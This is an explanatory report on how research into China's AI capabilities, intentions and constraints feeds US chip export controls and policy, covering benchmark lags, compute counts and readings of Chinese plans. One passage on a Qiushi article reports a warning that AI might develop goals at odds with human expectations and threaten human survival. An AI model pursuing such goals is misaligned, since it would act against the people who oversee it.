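# How research on China's AI capabilities and intentions shapes government decisions

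## What the research is, who uses it, and what counts as influence

Research on China's artificial intelligence (AI) is the analysis that governments use to judge how capable Chinese AI systems are, what China's leaders intend to do with them, and what limits their progress. It ranges from secret intelligence estimates to public think-tank reports. Scholars and journalists have best documented its use by American officials, who draw on it when they decide which chips US firms may sell to China, which military AI programmes to fund and what to raise with Beijing in talks.

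### Three questions about a rival

A capability estimate is a judgement of what a rival's AI systems, chips and people can do now or will be able to do by a given date. Intentions are what the rival's leaders want to achieve with AI. Constraints are shortages of chips, money, skilled people or reliable military data that limit what the rival can do, whatever its leaders want.

The chip industry has examples of evidence on intentions, capabilities and constraints. AI developers need specialised chips for compute, the processing power that trains and runs their models. In 2014 China's government announced that it wanted a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), written by the Congressional Research Service for members of Congress, describes this goal alongside military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology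 and firms serve military needs, and vice versa. Both are evidence of intention, but neither shows that China can build the chips. The Ascend AI chips of the Chinese company Huawei are evidence of capability. An example of a constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that such chips depend on, which some experts regard as a chokepoint for making them in China. Constraints can also loosen. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers would hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

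Mixing up the questions leads to bad policy. An export control works only if it exploits a constraint on the rival. If the rival can make the part at home, refusing to sell it reduces the seller's revenue and does the rival little harm. A diplomat who wants a deal on military AI needs to assess China's intentions, which even a precise count of its chips won't reveal.

Several kinds of institution study China's AI capabilities and intentions. Intelligence agencies use secret sources, and their reports reach few readers. Think tanks such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University work mostly from public material. Congress sometimes sets up commissions. Companies publish assessments of rivals but have a financial stake in the outcome. Official evaluators, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test Chinese models themselves.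 People also move between these institutions and the offices that make decisions. McGuire (2025), a think-tank analyst, told a House subcommittee about earlier work on export control policy at the White House, the State Department and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. Such moves can make it hard to tell whether an idea began in research or in government.

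### Export controls and the people who decide on them

Export controls are rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or services to certain countries or buyers. The United States limited exports mostly in wartime until the modern era of controls began in 1940, when Congress authorised the President to control exports of military equipment and munitions. A comprehensive peacetime system followed in 1949, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021). The current law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives the President authority to control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. It keeps the Commerce Control List, which lists controlled items, and the Entity List, which names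 foreign firms and people who can receive such items only under licence.

BIS also sets how strictly officials review licence applications, which can matter as much as the lists. Until January 2026, it reviewed applications to sell China the H200, an AI chip from the American designer Nvidia, under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers describe as an effective bar. It then switched to case-by-case review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Sellers still needed a licence after the change.

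BIS issues the rules but does not always make the decisions behind them. President Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, and BIS wrote a rule to carry it out. In November 2026 BIS issued another rule, on Chinese firms' remote use of American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, and adds licence requirements for five countries, including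 Malaysia and Singapore, because chips might leak from them.

A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides which firms are on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a firm and a unanimous vote to remove one. An analyst who persuades only one department can therefore prevent a firm's removal but cannot get a new firm added.

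The Pentagon reviews licence applications that other departments refer to it and separately plans its own AI programmes. Congress has constitutional power over foreign commerce and has delegated much of it to the President, but it could take some back. One bill, H.R. 6875, would generally bar licences for certain chips to China unless Congress approved them by joint resolution. Members also press the executive to act. The chairs of two House committees asked the State and Commerce Departments in writing for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, as Reuters reported in *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools*. Congress hears from researchers directly too. In April 2026 Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, urged a House panel to "hold the line on export controls", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter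 AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

### Influence as a comparison

Research influences a government decision if, without it, officials would have chosen something else, or the same thing later or in a weaker form. Most of the difficulty in this field arises because nobody can observe what officials would have done without the research. Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar of how governments use social research, applied the same test to evaluations of government programmes in her 1987 address *Evaluation for Decisions*. She said that things usually seem to go along much as they would have if nobody had done the evaluation.

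It is easy to confuse a policy's effects with the influence of research on the decision to adopt it. In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Allen (2025) discussed what might have happened if the Biden administration had not blocked exports of advanced AI chips. That comparison concerns the effect of the controls, so a senator could accept all of it and still doubt that research had led the administration to impose them.

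Weiss also gave the field much of its vocabulary. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss 1979) describes seven ways of thinking about the use of research, three of which matter most for policy on China. In instrumental use, officials settle a choice once research supplies knowledge they lacked. In conceptual use, ideas from many studies slowly change how officials see a problem, often without anyone remembering where the ideas came from. In tactical use, officials cite research to defend a position, often one they have already taken.

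Clear cases of instrumental use are uncommon. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the example of census results, which determine by formula how many seats each state has in Congress. It also reports that evidence-based programmes accounted for about $1.2 billion of the $670 billion that Washington spent on non-military discretionary programmes in 2011, or under 0.2%, which is a rough gauge of how far government tied money to findings. The Council holds that officials who use research are more likely to be reinforcing an opinion than changing it. Weiss thought conceptual use was the most common kind. In a 1977 line quoted by Conaway, an education policy specialist, she wrote that officials turn to research more to get their bearings on a problem than to find an answer to it.

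Her reasons fit export policy fairly well. Most decisions involve many people, so no single reader can act on a report alone, and no study covers everything an official has to weigh. Some decisions, in her word, accrete. Various offices take small steps that each close off a few options, and eventually there is a policy that nobody chose on any particular day.

Weiss was writing about evaluations of programmes such as welfare and schooling, and security policy may differ because fewer people decide and much of the evidence is secret. Demand for experts also rises with danger. The Stimson Center's *What the Last Century of Efforts to Bridge the Beltway/Ivory Tower Gap* (2023) traces how Washington drew heavily on social scientists in the two world wars and how the two sides drifted apart once a threat receded. If the pattern holds, rivalry with China should make officials more eager to read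 research. But the paper is a history of how eagerly the government recruited scholars, with much less evidence on whether recruiting them changed its decisions.

### Why a citation or a meeting proves little

Suppose a new rule on chips cites a think-tank report in a footnote. The official who drafted the rule may have changed course after reading the report. The official may also have absorbed the same idea over five years of briefings and cited its latest version, or decided first and then asked an aide to find a source. The footnote would be identical in each case, so it can't show whether the report influenced the rule. A calendar entry for a meeting can't show influence either, since officials may invite analysts because they already agree with them.

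Counting citations can also understate influence, because conceptual use often leaves no citation and officials cannot cite a secret assessment in a public rule. Interviews are of limited help. The National Research Council notes that outsiders have no access to users' thinking and that users themselves probably cannot sharply distinguish the ways they use knowledge. Users also have a motive to exaggerate their use of research because, as Weiss observed, officials who commission and cite studies look like good decision makers to their colleagues and the public.

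Research may influence a government's decision even when officials cite it to defend a view they already hold. For example, an official might win an argument between departments by pointing to a study, and would have lost without it. The study would then have changed the decision without changing the official's mind. Weiss's categories describe how people use research but don't measure the size of its effect.

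The remote-access rule of November 2026 may have resulted from earlier analysis, a scandal, or both. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would already have limited China's access to advanced chips through cloud services abroad. The Trump administration rescinded it, and in September 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed third-party computing among the routes still open to China. Analysts who had pointed out the gap could therefore claim some credit for the 2026 rule. But *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Quite possibly the scandal explains the rule's timing and the earlier analysis explains its content. Political scientists test such explanations by process tracing, which means working out what evidence each explanation predicts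 and checking whether it exists. A memo recommending the rule before the scandal broke would favour the analysts' influence, while a first draft from the week after would favour the scandal's.

### A decision with a threshold

An invented example shows how the influence of research can differ from its quality. Suppose a control on some chip would do the United States 10 units of harm, through lost sales and quarrels with allies, whatever happens. The control averts a loss of 40 units if the rival is within a year of parity in AI, and nothing if the rival is further behind. Let *p* be the probability officials assign to the rival being that close. The expected net benefit of the control is then 40*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* is above 25%.

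Officials who start with an estimate of 10% read a report and raise it to 20%. The expected net benefit of the control rises from −6 to −2, which is still negative, so they don't impose it. Other officials read a different report and raise their estimate from 20% to 30%. The expected net benefit rises from −2 to +2, so they impose the control. Both groups raised their estimates by ten points, but only the second report influenced a decision, because it moved the estimate past 25%.

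The report that moved officials to 30% could change policy even if it was wrong. Suppose 20% is the right estimate on all the available evidence, and that report counted some of the rival's chips twice. The careful report that brought officials to 20% changed nothing, while the careless one led them to adopt a policy with an expected loss of 2 units. A poor report can matter more than a good one because it arrives when officials are close to the threshold for changing policy. So a think tank's record of policy changes is not evidence that its reports were accurate.

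Research can also change the other numbers. Evidence about intentions might convince officials that a rival at parity would do twice the damage they had assumed. The loss would then be 80 and the threshold 12.5%, so officials who put the chance of parity at 20% would now favour the control without changing their estimate of the rival's capability. Evidence about constraints might show that the rival could replace most of the chips from its own factories, so that the control would avert a loss of only 8 units. The control would then not be worth its cost of 10, however likely officials thought parity was.

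Dividing the credit among several reports is harder still. If officials start at 10% and read two reports that each add ten points, they reach 30% and impose the control. Removing either report would have left them at 20%, and they would not have acted, so each report could be credited with the whole decision. With three such reports they would have reached 40%, and removing any one would have left the control in place. No single report then made the difference, although the three together reversed the policy. This is why claims about a body of research are often easier to defend than claims about one famous report.

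### From evidence to the risk of war

Research on China's AI affects great-power risk, the probability and likely severity of war between the strongest states, only through a series of steps. Analysts first have to turn evidence, such as a test score or a procurement notice, into an estimate. The estimate has to reach officials and change what they believe, and the new belief has to tip a decision that several departments share. Whether that last step happened with the chip controls of October 2022 is still disputed. After a decision, China responds, and its response may leave both countries less safe than before, a pattern scholars call a security dilemma. Analysts can check many capability estimates within a year or two, when the next Chinese model or chip appears, but they have no comparable test for the effect on the risk of war.

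## How analysts measure China's AI capability

Analysts estimate China's AI capability by counting papers and researchers, testing Chinese models, adding up the chips that Chinese firms can use, and surveying how widely AI has spread through the economy. The results can look contradictory. In late 2026 the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best public American one on a general index of test scores. Yet since 2022 the United States had received roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China. Officials could therefore conclude that the race is close or that the United States has nearly won it, depending on which measure they see.

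### Papers and people

To count publications, an analyst picks a database and a definition of AI, assigns papers to countries by their authors' employers, and adds up each country's total. The totals depend on how the analyst counts papers with authors in more than one country. If a paper has two authors in Beijing and one in Boston, whole counting gives each country one paper, while fractional counting gives China two-thirds of a paper and the United States one-third. Because raw totals measure quantity, many analysts count only highly cited work.

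In 2019, Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle projected that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited 1% of AI papers by 2025. But paper counts proved a poor guide to products. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that when the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts put American technology three years or more ahead of China's. Leading companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so paper counts miss much of the work officials most want to know about.

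Talent counts have a similar weakness. The think tank MacroPolo looked at researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest. China had 47% of them by country of first degree, and the United States had 18%. The United States had 42% by place of work, and China had 28%. An analyst could use the same list to argue that either country was ahead. The figures are also out of date, and a conference paper is weak evidence that its author can train a very large model, which few people ever get the chance to do.

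### Measuring a lag

Test scores are more direct evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and analysts turn scores into time with a subtraction:

lag = date the follower first reached a score − date the leader first reached it

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this to open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. The strongest are Chinese, so analysts often use open-weight models as a stand-in for China, although this leaves out Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the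 lag was 64 days. By 3 December, no open-weight model had done better and the lag had grown to 93 days.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot had already unveiled the model on 23 October. Counting to that date gives 52 days, which is the best guide to how long Moonshot took to catch up. Someone who needed to run the model on private machines waited 64 days, and in early December the best open-weight model trailed by 93 days.

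A lag measured to the present grows by a day every day and drops when a new Chinese model comes out, so estimates made the week of a Chinese release tend to be low. In July 2026, after releases by Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (The article discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper that published it.) Raschka later put the lag of Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, at 95 days.

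Analysts also have to decide what counts as catching up. Raschka's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model released in July 2024, is 71 days, which matches the time since OpenAI launched GPT-4o that May. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using its own composite of four benchmarks, judged that open models didn't match GPT-4o until China's DeepSeek V3 in December, a lag of seven months. It scored DeepSeek V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o at 95.5, so a rule requiring an equal score would have produced a longer lag.

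Extrapolating from a few such points is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend on one index and projected that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

### Why estimates run from three months to ten

Some of the spread comes from differences in what the tests cover. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared models on a cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was roughly level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

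Cybersecurity doesn't explain the whole difference between Epoch's six to seven months and Raschka's three, because Epoch measured a different model, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were out. A fairer comparison uses the same model for both cybersecurity and general capability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi on simulated computer networks and found it about level with an Anthropic model from June. That puts Kimi four to five months behind, counting to the release of its weights, compared with 64 days on the general index. Kimi does seem weaker at hacking than at the average task, but by less than Epoch's and Raschka's figures imply.

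Whether the questions are secret matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used about 110 results from 17 benchmarks. It found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Public questions can leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to tests they expect journalists to quote. Closed models can benefit from this too, so the difference suggests that open models benefit more.

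Scores may also overstate how well a model does ordinary work. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed models on Epoch AI's general index. But when Epoch's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, the kind the closed models handled best.

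Another approach measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in human working time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluation group METR and found that the best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and a ratio of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling (log₂ 1.74 ≈ 0.8), so open models are about 4.4 months behind. Mozilla campaigns for open software and has an interest in finding a small gap, but its result is close to Epoch's.

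Which figure is most useful depends on the decision. An official worried about hacking needs to know how far China lags in cybersecurity, while one judging whether Chinese firms can do original work should give more weight to private tests.

### How the US government tests Chinese models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described its method in detail in its July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. The testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers with the developer's recommended settings. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup, then tested the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics.

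To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a statistical method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its published scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time.

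GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026, a lag of about four months. The lag was therefore shorter in cybersecurity, contrary to what the Epoch and Raschka figures suggest. The gap between Chinese and American models varied far more on individual benchmarks. On one mathematics test GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, both so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish them. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

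Other CAISI results from 2026 fit a lag of several months, including its spring estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch ranked the model the same way.

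There are reasonable criticisms of the tests. Outsiders cannot check a private benchmark, although keeping it private protects it from leaking. CAISI ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, so it measured the most they could do, which is more than their public versions will do for a user. Small set-up choices also change the scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics results fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. A single ability score does not distinguish a model that is slightly weaker at everything from one that is excellent at mathematics and poor at software.

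The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of building working attacks from known software flaws. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The evaluators did not name the American models, so readers can't look up their release dates and work out how far behind Kimi is in time.

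CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology and enforces the chip controls. When its parent agency, NIST, announced the first tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made it clear that "American AI dominates". The 2026 report gives error margins and methods that critics can examine, and Lutnick's remark is not evidence that anyone adjusted a score. But officials who read only the press release get the department's interpretation along with the results.

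### Distillation and unreleased models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. When a developer uses distillation, the lag measures how quickly it can copy an existing model, which may be much faster than it could build an equally capable one alone. A distilled model may also imitate the stronger model best on familiar kinds of question, and so score higher on public tests than on private ones. The LessWrong figures are consistent with this, but leaked test questions would explain them equally well.

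Whether a Chinese model learned from an American one matters a good deal to someone designing chip controls, because distillation lets a developer reach a given score with less compute, and because that developer's progress would slow if the American company cut off access. It doesn't matter to a network defender, who faces the same attack either way.

Unreleased models distort the lag in either direction. Developers hold models back for testing or for safety, and Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The correction is simple in principle:

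true lag = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

If Anthropic had kept a model private for 90 days before release and Moonshot had kept its own private for 30, a public lag of 64 days would be a true lag of 124. Outsiders rarely know how long either model was private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models, and intelligence agencies presumably have a better idea than the public of how much earlier.

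### Counting compute

Chip counts measure what China's developers have to work with. The calculation is

compute = number of chips × performance per chip × share in use

added up over every type of chip and every way that Chinese firms obtain them. The table uses invented figures, with performance relative to one reference chip, to show how the uncertainty builds up.

| Source of chips | Number of chips | Performance | Share in use | Compute |
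|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 500,000 | 0.6 | 80% | 240,000 |
| Smuggling | 50,000–300,000 | 1.0 | 80% | 40,000–240,000 |
| Rental overseas | 100,000–400,000 | 1.0 | 90% | 90,000–360,000 |
| Domestic production | 400,000–1,000,000 | 0.5 | 60% | 120,000–300,000 |
| Total | | | | 490,000–1,140,000 |

If the United States has 4.9 million units in use, it has 10 times as many as China in the low case and 4.3 times as many in the high case. Analysts can disagree this much without making arithmetic errors because smugglers hide their shipments, cloud contracts are private, and chipmakers seldom publish how many working chips they produce. Analysts can also count a chip twice, once for the country where it is located and again for the Chinese firm that rents it.

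Chip performance is also hard to reduce to one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that a new chip can bring a much larger improvement in running trained models than its raw speed suggests. An analyst who compares chips only by raw speed may therefore misjudge how much they differ in practice.

Epoch's count of chips by location puts 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven. China's share therefore excludes any compute that Chinese firms rent in other countries. If they rented, say, 3% of the world total, the ratio would fall to 5.5.

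Analysts can convert the ratio into a time lag. New computing capacity doubles about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings, so if China's stock followed the same path, it would be about 25 months behind. Chinese models trail American ones by much less than that. Distillation, efficient methods and tests that overstate their abilities could each explain part of the difference, as could American firms' use of much of their compute to serve customers. No one knows how much each contributes, which makes it much harder to predict how a chip control will affect Chinese models.

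### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, under two American policies. Under looser controls, Chinese firms rent American chips through the big US cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5 if China struggles to expand its own chip production, or 3 if it succeeds. Under strict enforcement, Washington closes off smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200. The ratio in 2027 is then 12 instead of 6. By 2030 it rises to 17 if Chinese production grows slowly, or drops to 5 if it grows fast.

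The range under strict enforcement looks much wider mostly because the ratios divide by a smaller Chinese total. If the American total in 2030 is 100 units in every case, China has 20 units with weak domestic production and 33 with strong production under looser controls. Under strict enforcement, it has 6 and 20. Strong production therefore adds 13 or 14 units under either policy, and strict enforcement removes 13 or 14 at either level of production. On these ratios, China's domestic production matters about as much by 2030 as America's choice of policy.

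Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance. If they are right, the realistic choice is between looser controls with weak Chinese production and strict controls with strong production. The American lead in 2030 is fivefold either way, though strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027. If Chinese production grows at the same pace regardless of controls, strict enforcement leaves a larger lead in 2030 too. Rhodium expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two, partly because the White House fears Chinese retaliation.

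### Adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that analysts are wrong to focus so much on the frontier. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding holds that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy, which takes decades. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemical invention, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding credits the spread of new machine tools across many American industries and the large supply of ordinary engineers who could apply them. In a 2023 article, Ding found that China was much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, so analysts who count papers and patents overestimate its power.

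A country with a slightly worse AI model can gain more than its rival if its people use AI for more of their work. As a rough calculation, suppose one country's AI saves 30% of the time on each task where people use it, and they use it for 10% of tasks. The economy saves 3% of its working time. If a rival's slightly older model saves 27% per task, but people there use it for 15% of tasks, the rival saves about 4%.

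How far the argument applies to AI depends on how quickly AI's effects arrive. Rhodium describes a dispute over whether AI that builds its own successors without human help would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. If the advantage is decisive and comes within a few years, slow adoption across farms and factories will hardly matter. Some uses also don't need wide adoption. In Epoch's experiments, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, which a small team could afford even in a country where few businesses use AI. Ding's argument is stronger for productivity and the tax revenue and industrial capacity that come with it.

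Adoption is also the hardest of these to measure. Surveys differ on whether a firm "uses" AI if one employee consults a chatbot, and analysts can learn little from a model's downloads about who runs it or for what. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and said much of this use was hard to track. An American manufacturer that runs a Chinese model adds to American output, so the worldwide popularity of Chinese models is poor evidence of how far AI has spread inside China.

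## How analysts judge China's intentions and constraints

Analysts can test what a Chinese model can do by running it on their own servers, but they have no comparable test of what China's leaders want. They infer it from plans, speeches, budgets, military contracts, company behaviour and debates among Chinese experts. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided such evidence into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or gesture, such as a promise, that a government can make whether or not it is sincere. An index is behaviour, such as spending heavily on a factory, that is hard to fake because it depends on what the government really wants or can do. Much of the public evidence on China's AI aims consists of signals. Indices can also mislead, because a government that can't get enough chips may behave much like one that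 doesn't want them.

### Plans and speeches

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. Its best-known targets are a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth over 10 trillion yuan by 2030. It also called for Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level by then. A national plan is good evidence of which goals leaders publicly endorse and what local officials will get credit for pursuing. It is weaker evidence of what leaders would give up to reach those goals, because plans rarely rank their goals.

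English versions of the plan's most famous line differ. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes the aim as making China "the world's leading AI power by 2030". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, has China becoming "a world leader". The Chinese text refers to a *zhuyao* AI innovation centre of the world. *Zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so a translator must choose between "the world's primary AI innovation centre" and "a major world centre". Only the first means that no other country could hold the same position. The translation on Stanford University's DigiChina site uses "primary". An American official who reads that version will see a plan to overtake the United States, a reading the Chinese wording allows but doesn't require.

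The State Council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumer services and government. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes its goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, but the official target is for the use of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 90%. China might reach that target with phones and chatbots while many factories changed little. Transformer points out that the initiative doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one. This suggests that planners are paying more attention to AI, but it doesn't show which kind of AI they want.

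What Chinese leaders say in speeches depends heavily on the audience. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping told an international conference in Shanghai that China would champion a new global AI order, and promoted open-source technology. At about the same time, Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models, according to Tan's *China wants the world to use its AI* (2026). What Xi tells the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, is probably a better guide to domestic priorities. In April 2025 he told them to be "strongly oriented toward applications", but state media published an account of the session, so this was also a message to the public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites that session but still concludes that Party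 leaders treat AI as "a zero-sum contest for national survival".

Chinese officials' warnings about AI are also hard to interpret. In a September 2026 essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including threats to the political regime. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported the essay alongside China's refusal to slow AI development. Chen's fears could lead to tighter political control of AI at home without making China's leaders any less eager to develop it.

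### What translation and quotation can change

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Transformer quotes the 2026 Five-Year Plan as promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" and reads the phrase as cautious. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, translates a planning passage with matching wording as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The capital letters suggest the machine Silicon Valley companies hope to build, while "general-purpose AI" could just mean a more versatile product. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, who think China is pursuing AGI, also put the term first among common misconceptions in the interview *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*. Context sometimes settles the meaning,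 as it does for the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has the term in its name and whose head, Zhu Songchun, has argued in detail about what true AGI would require.

Quoting a single sentence can be just as misleading. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that some Chinese readers take the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A follow-up on the journal's website, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), gives the warning one sentence. The same paragraph covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on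 water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and the rest of the article is largely about poor countries' lack of access to AI and disagreements over values. The article gives many reasons for international rules but doesn't call for a slowdown, whereas someone who saw only the warning might expect China's leaders to welcome a pause.

### Budgets, contracts and companies

Spending can indicate a company's intentions, and it is harder to fake than a speech. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives these figures in his testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). Lower spending could mean that Chinese companies care less about the most advanced models, or equally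 that they can't buy the chips or raise the money. Chan thinks both constraints and government priorities matter.

The chip industry shows how hard it is to separate China's intentions from its constraints. The Dutch company ASML cannot sell the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, so Chinese factories make their best chips by putting each one through older machines several times, which raises costs and ruins many chips. Chinese-made chips still took about 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and the factories are aiming for a fivefold increase in advanced output within two years. Chan describes the effort as "Manhattan Project-like", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The effort is strong evidence that China's leaders want to stop depending on American chips, but it gives little indication of what they want the chips for, since hospitals, armies and AGI laboratories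 can all use them.

Constraints can also shape what leaders want. China's population has fallen for four years in a row, which VandeHei links to the country's enthusiasm for robots. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that each country imagines AI's future based on its existing strengths and shortages, which in China's case are strong manufacturing and too few chips.

Military procurement notices are more specific than budgets. They list a buyer, a product and sometimes a price, but they leave out secret purchases and can't show whether the product worked.

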